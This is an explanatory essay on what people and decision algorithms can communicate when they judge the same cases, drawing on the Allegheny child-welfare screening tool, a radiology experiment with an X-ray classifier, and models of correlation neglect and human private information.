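# Communication limits between people and algorithms that decide together

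## What a person and an algorithm can and cannot tell each other

In many institutions, a person and an algorithm now judge the same case before anyone acts on it. Hospitals run early-warning models for sepsis alongside their clinicians, and over 60 percent of the US population lives where courts use risk scores in pretrial release decisions, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The person and the algorithm rarely work from the same facts. Neither can fully explain how it reached its answer, and often they exchange only a number or a verdict. Researchers who study these limits examine what fails to get across, why, and how this harms the decision.

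The child-protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is one of the best-documented examples. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed its staff and describe their routine in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. A teacher or a relative phones to report a concern about a child. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in county databases and sometimes phones other people who know the case. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a predictive model in use since August 2016, and recommends screening the report in, which leads to an investigation, or screening it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. The county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024) counts more than 80 such decisions a day. According to *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the tool, the AFST does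 not cover allegations of abuse or severe neglect because the law requires an investigation in any case.

The tool draws on records the county already holds, such as earlier referrals, time in jail or juvenile probation, and birth certificates, but has no access to the call. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which uses 126 variables per child, selected from 451. The model uses these to estimate the probability that the child will be in court-ordered care outside the home within two years. The software ranks the estimates, converts them into scores from 1 to 20, each covering five percent of the cases, and shows the screener the highest score of any child on the report.

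Some reports show a label instead of a numerical score. Under the rules the department described in 2024, a score of 18 or more with a child under 16 in the household displays "high-risk protocol" and sets the default decision to investigation. A score of 12 or less with all children aged seven or older displays "low-risk protocol" and sets the default to dismissal. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do so.

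### Six channels

Inputs are the facts a person or an algorithm has when judging a case. The process is the rule or series of steps that turns inputs into an answer. The output is the answer passed on: a score, probability, recommendation, flag or decision. At the hotline, the screener's inputs are the call and whatever records they have opened, and the output is a recommendation. The tool's inputs are its 126 variables, its process is a formula, and its output is the score or label on the screen. Each of the three could be passed from person to algorithm or from algorithm to person, which makes six channels.

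| Channel | What crosses at the hotline | What blocks the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Person's inputs to the algorithm | The people on the report and their roles; since 2018, a category for each allegation | No field holds the caller's account, motives or circumstances |
| Algorithm's inputs to the person | Nothing on the score display, though the screener can open the county's records separately | Hundreds of data elements per case and little time to read them |
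| Person's process to the algorithm | Nothing | The screener's reasoning has no coded form, and the tool has no place to enter it |
| Algorithm's process to the person | Basic training in how to run the tool and view the score | The county withholds detail to prevent gaming; 126 weights are too many to apply by eye |
| Person's output to the algorithm | Nothing during the case; some consequences turn up later as new records | The tool runs before the screener decides |
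| Algorithm's output to the person | A score from 1 to 20, or a protocol label | A rank replaces the probability, one child's score stands for all, and a label hides the number |

The fifth row has a small exception. The tool's variables include earlier referrals and case openings, so a decision made today can affect a later score if someone reports the same family again. This passes information to the algorithm slowly and loses most of it.

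### Why so little crosses

An algorithm cannot use facts that are never recorded. The first version of the tool used no information about the allegation. The second added categories such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse" and "Parent/Child Conflict", because staff wanted the allegation to count, but a category cannot distinguish a dangerous conflict from an ordinary one. Kawakami and colleagues describe a case in which the caller was worried about a relative who was visiting the child, but the tool's data did not include the visit. Adding more fields would help only up to a point. In *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, Schrills and Franke (2026) argue that people cannot pass on what they perceive without altering it, so they contribute an interpretation, whereas a machine contributes data. In their example from emergency care, an algorithm predicts from health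 data what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that the patient does not speak the language and will need more. Their conceptual framework still needs empirical validation, but it fits the hotline, where even a very long form would record the screener's interpretation of the call rather than the call itself.

Another obstacle is that screeners have access to more records than they have time to read. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) recounts that many jurisdictions gave hotline workers access to criminal-history and public-assistance databases because a call alone often gives too little information to establish whether a child is at risk. Allegheny County DHS reports that before it introduced the tool, screeners sent nearly half of the lowest-risk reports to investigation and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. It blames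 this partly on records that screeners could not review efficiently. The tool's own scores probably define "lowest" and "highest" risk here, in which case the figures measure disagreement with the model as well as error.

The tool's process is simple enough to state, though for many algorithms it would not be. Vaithianathan and colleagues chose a LASSO regression, which adds up weighted variables and drops those that contribute little. They compared it with a random forest, which combines the results of 500 decision trees. For each model, they measured the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in placement would score above one that did not. This was 76.0 percent for the LASSO and 76.3 percent for the random forest. The LASSO performed almost as well, and its plain set of weights was easier to implement and check. The report lists the variables, and the county will supply the weights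 on request.

The screeners nevertheless knew very little about how the tool worked, and one of them asked the visiting researcher to explain it. Kawakami and colleagues trace this to a deliberate choice by the tool's designers and administrators, who feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted if they understood the formula. Staff responded by betting on scores and by rerunning the tool with slightly different data to see how the score changed. The obstacle in this direction is therefore mostly secrecy, which is odd because a patient member of the public could learn more from the website than the screeners learned in training.

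Although nobody keeps the screener's own process secret, people's explanations may not match how they decided, a long-standing finding in psychology. A programmer, by contrast, can always trace the computation that produced a model's output. Even if a screener could explain a judgment perfectly, there would be no way to enter the explanation into the tool. One screener wanted to remove items from the calculation and see the resulting score, but the display doesn't allow this. When a supervisor overrides a high-risk default, the county requires a written justification, which documents the decision but doesn't change the score.

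These causes need different fixes. Better training would overcome the secrecy but would not create a missing record, and a comment box is useless if the model cannot process the comments. Some blocks also serve a purpose. The caseworker who investigates a family never sees the score, and the department presents this as a safeguard because it keeps the score from affecting the finding of maltreatment or a decision to remove the child.

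### What each side lacks

Private information means inputs that only one side has. The content of the call is the screener's private information. The county's records are not strictly private to the algorithm, since the screener may open them, but they are nearly so on a busy day, when the screener has little time to read them.

Visibility is one-way when only one side can see the other's inputs or outputs. The screener sees the score and can look up most of what went into it, but the tool receives neither the call nor the recommendation.

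Opacity means that one side does not know the rule the other uses to reach its answers. It can persist when both have the same facts, and it can exist in both directions. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (2022) includes this two-way opacity in a formal model of repeated exchange. Neither side knows the true rule T. In round *i*, the human has an approximation H of that rule and the machine has an approximation M, and each may never fully know the other's. The paper therefore treats intelligibility as something both sides need, while most work on explanation looks only at what the machine reveals to the person.

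A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens among cases given that number. If a calibrated model gives each of a thousand children a 30 percent chance of an event, about three hundred of them should experience it. The hotline's score is not a probability. Among test cases with the top score of 20, around 55 percent ended in placement (removal from home) within two years, but a screener could not work that out from the "20". The first version was even harder to interpret because it showed the higher of two models' scores, one predicting placement and the other a further report to the hotline. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the older of two siblings scored 12 for placement and 15 for a further report, the younger scored 7 and 11, and the screener saw "15". The screener could not tell from that number which of the two outcomes it referred to. The second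 version dropped the model for further reports.

Complementarity is the condition in which the person and the algorithm together do better than either alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, express this as a lower loss than either achieves separately, and note that experiments have often failed to produce it even with carefully designed systems. Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity*, write the same condition with a function F that measures the quality of a way of deciding:

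F(joint) > max{F(human), F(algorithm)}

Complementarity is a demanding standard because a hotline's screeners could do better with the model than without it and still fall short, if the model alone would have done even better.

### Three ways to divide the work

The hotline is an example of the first common arrangement, in which the algorithm advises on all or nearly all cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period in which 92.5 percent of reports came with a score. The person has two sets of evidence and can weigh them, as the hotline's screeners did when a technical fault produced wrong scores.

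In the second arrangement, the algorithm screens all cases and passes on a few, as hospital sepsis alerts do. Clinicians receive alerts only about flagged patients, so the absence of an alert also conveys information, which is easy to misread. Liu and colleagues cite an external validation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in which the model missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Too many flags are also a problem, because staff stop responding to them.

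The third is a hand-off, in which the algorithm decides some cases and leaves the rest to a person, or a person delegates cases to the algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe models that learn when to defer based on both their own accuracy and the human's. The person and the algorithm need to share little information about any single case. But the system needs a good estimate of who is likely to be right, and whatever the side that doesn't decide knew about the case is lost.

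Rastogi and colleagues describe advice and hand-offs with one formula, in which the final decision on a case is a weighted average of the two separate decisions and the weights add up to one. A hand-off gives one side all the weight, while blending gives both sides some. In a simulation with ten equally important facts, the researchers varied how many facts both sides could see and calculated the best possible weights. Blending the two decisions on each case was useful when the sides shared few facts, but choosing one side for each case was more useful when they shared many. Both sides were simple linear models and the weights were the best attainable, so the gains are an upper limit that a real team may never reach.

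### Where the two sides differ

The taxonomy in the same paper divides the differences between human and machine decisions into four parts. It is meant to help researchers find where complementarity could come from, but they can also use it to ask whether communication could remove each difference.

- Task definition. The two sides may pursue different objectives: a banker cares about keeping a client as well as about the risk of default. They may also measure different things under one name. A hospital tool used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need, which led to worse provision for Black patients. The hotline has a milder case of this. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a public web page, describes the score as the likelihood of harm to a child, while the model's actual target is placement outside the home. A sentence on the screen could correct the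 misunderstanding, though it would not turn placement into a good measure of harm.
- Input. The sides have different information about the case, as when a doctor can see the patient and the model cannot. Communication could close this gap wherever someone can put the fact into a form that the other side can use. They also have different past experience. A model learns from narrow slices of a great many decisions, a person from a lifetime spread over many domains, and no message about a case could carry either one across.
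- Internal processing. People reason with causal theories of the world and use quick rules of thumb, while most models fit statistical patterns and can register numerical differences too small for a person to notice. Each has its own biases. An explanation can convey why one answer came out as it did, but it does not give the recipient the other side's way of seeing the next case.
- Output. A hotline model can recommend investigating or not; a screener can also pick up the phone and find out more. People explain themselves in terms that other people find meaningful. They tend to give verdicts instead of probabilities, and when they do state a confidence, their scales differ. Models can state their uncertainty as a number, although it is not always well calibrated. Better reporting on both sides could narrow that difference. It would not alter the fact that a standard model gives the same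 answer to the same inputs every time, and gives it faster, while a person may judge an identical file differently on another day.

Closing every gap between a person and an algorithm would be undesirable even if it were possible, because two decision-makers alike in all these respects would have nothing to add to each other. Rastogi and colleagues criticise experiments that look for a benefit from combining the two sides after removing people's private information or giving untrained participants a task for experts. The two sides need to tell each other whatever bears on the case at hand. Among the differences in the taxonomy, information about the case is the most promising to communicate, because a single fact, such as a father's absence from the household, can change the right answer and fits in one sentence.

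## Facts that only one side can see

A sentence such as "the father has moved out" is useful only to someone who doesn't already know it, and the recipient can tell at once whether they do. The recipient can't make the same check with a score, because it merges everything the algorithm used into one number. Suppose a screener at the Allegheny hotline has read about a family's earlier referrals and then sees a score of 17, with no indication of which records produced it. The score should hardly change the screener's mind if those referrals account for most of it, but it should matter a good deal if it comes mainly from jail records that the screener had no time to open.

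### Counting the X-ray twice

A small medical example shows the harm this can do. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often that evidence turns up in patients with the disease as in patients without it.

Suppose that 10 percent of patients like this one have pneumonia, which makes the starting odds 1 to 9. The doctor and the algorithm both have the chest X-ray, which multiplies the odds by 6. Only the doctor knows the patient's history, which halves them. Counting everything once gives

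1/9 × 6 × 1/2 = 1/3, or a probability of 25 percent.

The algorithm has no history to work with, so it stops at 1/9 × 6 = 2/3 and reports 40 percent. Nothing in that number is new to the doctor, who should stay at 25 percent. But a doctor who takes the report for a second opinion will notice that 40 percent means six times the starting odds, and will multiply by 6 again:

1/3 × 6 = 2, or a probability of 67 percent.

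The X-ray has now been counted twice, which has made an unlikely diagnosis the most likely one. The correct probability is 25 percent if the algorithm relied on that same X-ray, but 67 percent if it relied on an equally informative blood test that the doctor had not seen. The algorithm reports 40 percent in both cases.

Economists call the mistake of treating overlapping pieces of evidence as independent "correlation neglect". Two reports are independent in this sense if, among patients who all have the disease (or all lack it), knowing one report doesn't help predict the other. Two readings of the same X-ray are not independent, because a misleading shadow on the film will distort both.

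The mistake is most tempting when the person and the algorithm agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the algorithm each catch 70 percent of true cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 percent, while two independent flags raise it to 83.1 percent. But if both flags came from the same evidence read in the same way, the probability would stay at 6.5 percent.

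The pneumonia example assumes that the doctor and the algorithm read the image equally well. If the algorithm picks up details the doctor missed, it gives the doctor new information even though both saw the same image. The doctor could not tell how much new information it provides from a list of its inputs.

### The radiology experiment

The best evidence on how professionals handle this comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The radiologists always saw the chest X-ray. The researchers independently varied whether they also saw the algorithm's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which produced four conditions.

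The algorithm was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each possible finding and uses only the image. Both the algorithm and the radiologists therefore had the X-ray, but only the radiologists had the patient's history. The experimenters told the participants this, showed them fifty sample cases with the algorithm's output, and admitted only those who answered the comprehension questions correctly.

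Comparing a radiologist's judgment with and without the algorithm is harder than it sounds, since someone who reads a case twice may remember it. The researchers used three designs with different weaknesses:

- 159 radiologists read a fresh set of 15 patients in each condition and never met the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
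- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the algorithm and then again with it.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as closeness to the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history. The main results held when the researchers built the standard in several other ways.

On this measure the algorithm did better than 78 percent of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of the algorithm's prediction and a radiologist's report would have done better than 86 percent of them.

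The radiologists did not get that gain. Seeing the algorithm's prediction reduced the gap between their probabilities and the algorithm's by 18.3 percent, but it did not significantly change their average distance from the specialists' opinion. Reading with the algorithm also took about 4 percent longer. The clinical history reduced the distance from the specialists' opinion by 4.0 percent, so this private information was useful.

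The average is flat because gains and losses cancel out. Radiologists improved when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, and when they had been unsure themselves. They got worse when the algorithm's prediction fell in the middle of the range, and when they had been confident on their own that nothing was there. A person who combined the evidence correctly would not show this pattern, because extra information can't make that person's judgments worse on average.

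### Too little weight, and on the wrong thing

To find out what the radiologists were doing, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the cases that the same person had read both with and without the algorithm:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(evidence from the algorithm) + *d* × log(own odds)

The "evidence from the algorithm" is a likelihood ratio, like the 6 in the pneumonia example. For someone who updates correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the ratio includes only what the algorithm adds to the person's own reading. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the algorithm too little weight relative to their own view, which the paper calls automation neglect. A person may also get the ratio itself wrong by calculating it as though they had never looked at the X-ray. The paper calls this signal dependence neglect, a more general form of correlation neglect.

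The radiologists made both errors, with estimates of 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*. The version of the formula that ignored the overlap fitted the data far better than two versions that allowed for it, with a misfit statistic of 3.25 against 32.22 and 29.27.

A person who underweights the algorithm still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, while a person who ignores the overlap can adjust it in the wrong direction. If an algorithm gives a 30 percent probability for a finding that far fewer than 30 percent of patients have, that prediction on its own is evidence for the finding. But for a radiologist who has already seen something suspicious on the same film, it may be evidence against the finding, because a film that suspicious would normally have produced a higher number. In the experiment, radiologists who saw predictions between 20 and 60 percent raised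 their probabilities on average, when correct updating would have lowered them.

The researchers then sorted the cases by what this account predicted. Where it predicted that radiologists would move in the right direction without going too far, the algorithm moved them 0.095 closer to the specialists on a scale from 0 to 1. Where it predicted a move in the wrong direction, the algorithm moved them 0.042 further away.

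With the radiologists' weights, the doctor in the pneumonia example would end up at about 38 percent. That is much better than 67 percent, because giving the algorithm little weight also reduces the double counting. It is still worse than ignoring the algorithm, which would leave the doctor at the correct 25 percent.

The results can't be explained simply by radiologists revising only upwards for fear of missing something, because they did revise downwards when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, and this made them more accurate. Distrust doesn't explain much either, as only 16 percent of participants thought the algorithm inaccurate. In a later experiment on fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attributed people's weak response to algorithmic predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the algorithm.

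The formula deserves more caution than the treatment effects do, because the researchers registered the experiment in advance but not this part of the analysis. The formula also assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported without the algorithm capture everything the two readings of the film had in common. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had a false picture of the algorithm. The experiment does establish that telling people which inputs an algorithm uses is not always enough. These participants knew that it had only the X-ray, and their answers still fit the pattern of people who treat it as an independent source.

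### Later work on the same question

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the public data on all 227 radiologists and 324 cases. The original analysis focused on two broad findings and on reported probabilities. Martin used all fifteen findings for which the algorithm gave a prediction, and counted how often a radiologist's yes or no matched the specialists'. Accuracy was 90.09 percent without the algorithm and 90.61 percent with it. This small gain is broadly consistent with the original result of no significant improvement.

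Martin also examined which radiologists gained most from the algorithm. Accuracy without the algorithm was a weak predictor alone, but it became more informative once the analysis included calibration, which Martin measures as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less from the algorithm. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. It makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong are better at judging when to defer to the algorithm.

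This qualifies a 2024 analysis by Yu and colleagues of 140 of the radiologists, which found that performance without the algorithm did not consistently predict who would benefit. But the new result is fragile. In a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match theirs, neither association is statistically significant. When Martin looked only at readings made with the clinical history, the advantage of good calibration fell to 0.26 points and was no longer significant. The radiologist had private information in those readings, so calibration may help least where the overlap problem is most complicated, but there is too little data to settle this.

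*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) casts some doubt on the formula. In its experiment, 377 people in the United States judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. They stated a probability, saw a recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of initial and revised beliefs. If people multiplied their odds by a fixed factor, a recommendation would move them most when they were unsure and least when they were nearly certain. Instead, participants moved most when a recommendation contradicted a near-certain belief, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

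Two other models of belief change predicted these answers better than the kind of formula Agarwal and colleagues used. However, the radiologists were experts who saw probabilities, while these participants saw only a verdict, and half of them didn't know how accurate it was. The radiologists' failure to gain from the algorithm doesn't depend on any formula, but the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 do and may not apply when the algorithm issues verdicts.

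### When more information makes the decision worse

The radiology experiment shows that an informative prediction can do harm. Amin and colleagues set out to calculate when it will. For common measures of error, they split the benefit of showing someone an algorithm's answer into two parts:

benefit = value of what the answer adds − cost of using it badly

The first part is never negative. Showing the answer does damage whenever the second part is larger.

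To quantify this, they assume that the truth is a number and that there are many small, equally noisy clues to it. The person and the algorithm each have some of the clues and average them, and the algorithm reports its average. The overlap λ is the share of the algorithm's clues that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when all of the algorithm's clues are new to the person, to 1, when none are.

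The other ingredient is precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate, so that better information has higher precision. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τ_H that of the person's own clues and τ_A that of the algorithm's. A person working alone has an expected squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). A person who sees the algorithm's answer and wrongly treats it as independent simply adds up the precisions to get a total T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, and weights each source by its share of that total. The resulting error is

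1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error this person expects to make. The second is the price of the overlap. Comparing the whole expression with the error of the person alone shows that the algorithm helps only if

τ_A > (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H)

If the person already has less than half of the algorithm's information, the right-hand side is negative and even a weak algorithm improves decisions. Above one half, a weak algorithm makes decisions worse, and an algorithm must pass a threshold to be useful. The threshold rises with the person's own knowledge, so for a given overlap an expert needs a better algorithm than a novice.

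The algorithm working alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A), which eventually drops below the pair's error as τ_A grows. The table gives the best arrangement at the three levels of overlap that the paper illustrates, with τ₀ = τ_H = 1. The cut-off points follow from the paper's formulas.

| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with algorithm is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
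| 0.45 | Never | τ_A up to 1.55 | τ_A above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | τ_A up to 0.68 | τ_A from 0.68 to 1.10 | τ_A above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | τ_A up to 1 | Never | τ_A above 1 |

In the last row, the pair is never the best choice, however good the algorithm is. With these settings, this happens whenever the overlap is above 0.75. All three rows would be different for a person who accounts for the overlap correctly, because combining the two answers would always improve on either one alone.

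Improving an algorithm by collecting more clues from the same pool does little to reduce the overlap. The algorithm picks up familiar and unfamiliar clues in roughly constant proportion, so λ hardly changes. λ changes when the algorithm gets a new kind of input, such as another sensor, or when people change what they look at. Amin and colleagues suggest training algorithms to predict what people miss, which is one reason to deliberately restrict an algorithm's inputs.

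They also conclude that automation must eventually become the better choice if algorithms keep improving and people do not learn to use them better. But in their model, an algorithm can use only the clues it has access to. Where much of the evidence never enters a database, it may run out of clues before it improves enough that it should decide alone.

A second reservation, more important in practice, is that the person in this model ignores the overlap but otherwise gives the algorithm full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it about a quarter. If we repeat the calculation for a weak algorithm at a quarter of full weight, the overlap at which it starts to do harm rises from one half to seven eighths. The best weight for a weak algorithm is 1 − λ times its full weight, so a quarter is best when the person already has three quarters of its information. Some of what looks like neglect of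 the algorithm could therefore be a rough but sensible discount by people who can't see the overlap.

Another way to avoid the harm is to hide the algorithm's answer from the person. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) treat what the person sees as a design choice, because the way an algorithm's output is presented affects people's answers. They cite an experiment in which people did better when they were told that the algorithm had passed them a case but were not shown its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues similarly calculate that, given the mistakes radiologists make, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the algorithm or to the algorithm alone.

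### One weight for every case

A fixed discount on an algorithm's advice can be right on average but wrong in nearly every case, because the value of a person's private knowledge varies. A patient's history, for example, may be decisive in one case and irrelevant in another. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) tested whether people adjust for this. They suspected that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's using a constant weight, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. They call this naïve advice weighting.

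A shop manager who always splits the difference with an algorithm will forecast sales of 120 units when the algorithm forecasts 100 and the manager expects 140. This follows the algorithm too closely if the manager expects more because of a promotion that the algorithm has no record of, since the forecast should then be close to 140. It doesn't follow the algorithm closely enough if the manager has only read the same sales history more optimistically, since the forecast should then stay close to 100. No other fixed weight would get both cases right.

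In the first experiment, online participants who could see the algorithm's predictions predicted demand for 20 products. They leaned towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

The researchers then tried two remedies. In the second experiment, they told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it turned them into a prediction. This reduced the error by 25 percent. In the third, they steered participants away from averaging and towards departing from the algorithm's number only on the basis of their private information. This reduced the error by 34 percent.

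The first remedy's success seems inconsistent with the results for radiologists, who also knew the algorithm's inputs but gained nothing on average. Most likely, the tasks differ in how easily people can separate the things they know. A forecaster can compare two lists, find the one fact missing from the algorithm's, and adjust for it. A radiologist forms an impression of a film with the patient's history already in mind, and can't easily say afterwards how much of that impression came from the film. If so, a list of inputs will help most where private information consists of distinct facts, like the call to a child-protection hotline, and least where it affects how a person interprets everything else.

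The second remedy changes the question people answer, an idea with an earlier theoretical basis. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares two ways of collecting a person's judgment as an input to an algorithm. One is to ask for the person's own forecast, and the other is to ask how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to allow for what it has not taken into account. In the paper's stylised models, asking for an adjustment leads to more accurate predictions. Human judgment contains random error, and an adjustment need not include the person's noisy reading of facts the algorithm already has, as a full forecast does.

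The doctor in the pneumonia example would then report only that the patient's history halves the odds of pneumonia, rather than giving a probability. The algorithm's 40 percent is odds of 2/3, so halving them gives 1/3, or a probability of 25 percent, with the X-ray counted once. This works only if the doctor knows that the algorithm did not have the history, and can judge how much the history changes the odds without looking at the X-ray again.

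## Using what a person knows when it cannot be entered as data

The doctor in the pneumonia example knew that the algorithm lacked the patient's history, and could say how much the history mattered. Much professional knowledge is harder to put into words. A nurse may feel that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, or a call screener may hear something odd in a caller's voice, and no database has a field for either. But these impressions influence the decisions people record, and a statistician can compare those decisions with what happened later. An institution can therefore use an impression without anyone having to describe it.

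### Finding out whether the person knows more

We can test whether a person knows something that an algorithm lacks by looking at cases in which the algorithm's inputs are identical. Any algorithm limited to those inputs must give all these cases the same answer, so a person who can tell them apart must be using information outside those inputs. This is a better test than comparing average accuracy, because a person can have an extra fact and still make more mistakes overall.

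In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 2,893 patients who came to an emergency room with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They tested whether physicians' decisions carry information beyond the nine facts about a patient that the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard tool, uses to measure risk. Sorting the patients by these nine facts produced 669 groups. Within the groups, physicians' decisions to hospitalise or discharge still seemed to carry information about who would suffer an adverse event. But most groups contained only a handful of patients, so the data could not show for which patients this was true. Testing each group separately at the usual 5 percent level would also produce about 33 positive results by chance alone.

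Grouping the patients by score gives larger groups, and the physicians' decisions remained informative at most score values, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for hospitalisation. However, this shows only that physicians add something to this particular score, since a better formula using the same nine facts might have captured the same differences.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, describe a method that lies between these extremes:

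1. Choose the class of algorithms that the institution could realistically use, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of these algorithms has more than a slight relationship with the outcome. Formally, the covariance between any algorithm's prediction and the outcome must be no larger than a small number α. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relationship.)
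3. Within each group, check whether the person's recorded judgments still vary with the outcome.
4. Fit a simple formula in each group that predicts the outcome from the person's judgment alone. For a new case, find its group and apply that group's formula.

The cases within each group in step 2 are "indistinguishable" to the chosen algorithms. A case's group may reveal a lot about its risk, but the algorithms cannot further distinguish risk within the group. In the emergency-room study, the researchers limited the algorithms to decision trees with at most three questions in a row. This reduced more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics to seven groups, and the physicians' judgments still added information.

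Suppose that a hospital has two such groups of 100 patients, and that a doctor has noted for each patient whether they seemed worrying.

| Group | Doctor's note | Patients | Later had complications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worrying | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| A | Not worrying | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| B | Worrying | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| B | Not worrying | 60 | 3 | 5% |

The best available algorithm gives everyone in group A a 30 percent risk of complications and everyone in group B a 5 percent risk. In group A, the doctor's notes separate patients with a 60 percent risk from patients with a 10 percent risk, which the algorithm cannot do. The notes are worthless in group B, and the method gives them no weight there. Using the notes only in group A makes predictions correct for 173 of the 200 patients. Predicting "no complications" for everyone is correct for 165, and following the notes for everyone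 is correct for 137. A hospital that compared only these last two figures might well stop asking the doctor.

Alur and his co-authors also prove a lower limit on the gain. Within each group,

error using the judgment + 4 × (covariance of judgment and outcome)² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

where "error" is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. In group A the algorithm's error is 0.21, and the doctor's notes reduce it to 0.15. The exact gain is the squared covariance divided by the variance of the notes, or 0.12² / 0.24 = 0.06. The 4 in the formula comes from the fact that a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above one quarter. Here the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.0576, less the allowance for α.

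### What the test finds in X-rays and photographs

The researchers applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The majority opinion of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, neither the algorithms nor the radiologists were clearly better overall. But all eight algorithms gave a positive answer for the same 148 patients, and the radiologists could still partly distinguish those who had the condition from those who didn't. One radiologist recognised 84.0 percent of the patients in this group who had it and cleared 42.9 percent of those who didn't.

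This gain is smaller than it sounds. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had atelectasis. This radiologist was right about 107 patients, while the algorithms' "yes" for every patient was right about 106. Of the 35 patients the radiologist cleared, 17 had the condition. Sending those 35 home on the radiologist's word would be unwise, but the reading is still useful evidence. In this group, a "no" from the radiologist lowers the probability of atelectasis from 72 to 49 percent, and a "yes" raises it to 79 percent.

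The radiologists had only the X-ray, so they must have read it differently from the algorithms. The method can't distinguish a person who has an extra fact from one who makes better use of the same facts. The difference affects what to do next, because a better algorithm could eventually learn to read X-rays as the radiologist does, but training on X-rays can't teach it what a patient said.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing private information. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithms had only 33 features extracted from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The algorithm that Alur and colleagues built was right 72.2 percent of the time, and the most accurate set of participants was right 67.3 percent of the time. Within every set of photographs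 that the algorithm could not tell apart, the participants' guesses still carried information about which groups had succeeded.

The method requires past cases with both a recorded judgment and a known outcome. It also assumes that the prediction doesn't change the outcome. That assumption is reasonable for deciding whether a lung has collapsed, but not for a child-protection hotline, where an investigation may prevent the harm that the screener predicted.

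### Putting a value on the extra information

A test can establish that a person's judgment adds something without showing whether it is worth paying for. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure its value by asking how well an ideal decision-maker could do with it. Let R(D) be the best average payoff anyone could achieve by knowing only the decisions D, and R(D, V) the best average payoff from knowing the additional information V as well. The value of V to someone who already has D is

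R(D, V) − R(D)

If the payoff is lower squared error, the value of adding the doctor's note to the algorithm's prediction is 0.06 in group A, 0 in group B and 0.03 on average. Reversing the roles shows how much an algorithm adds to what people already know. The measure is an upper limit, since people may not use the information well.

The gap between the limit and actual performance can be large. The researchers analysed earlier data in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. An algorithm's predictions contained about 65 percent of the useful information in the data, and people's own decisions contained about 15 percent. When people saw the algorithm's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30 percent.

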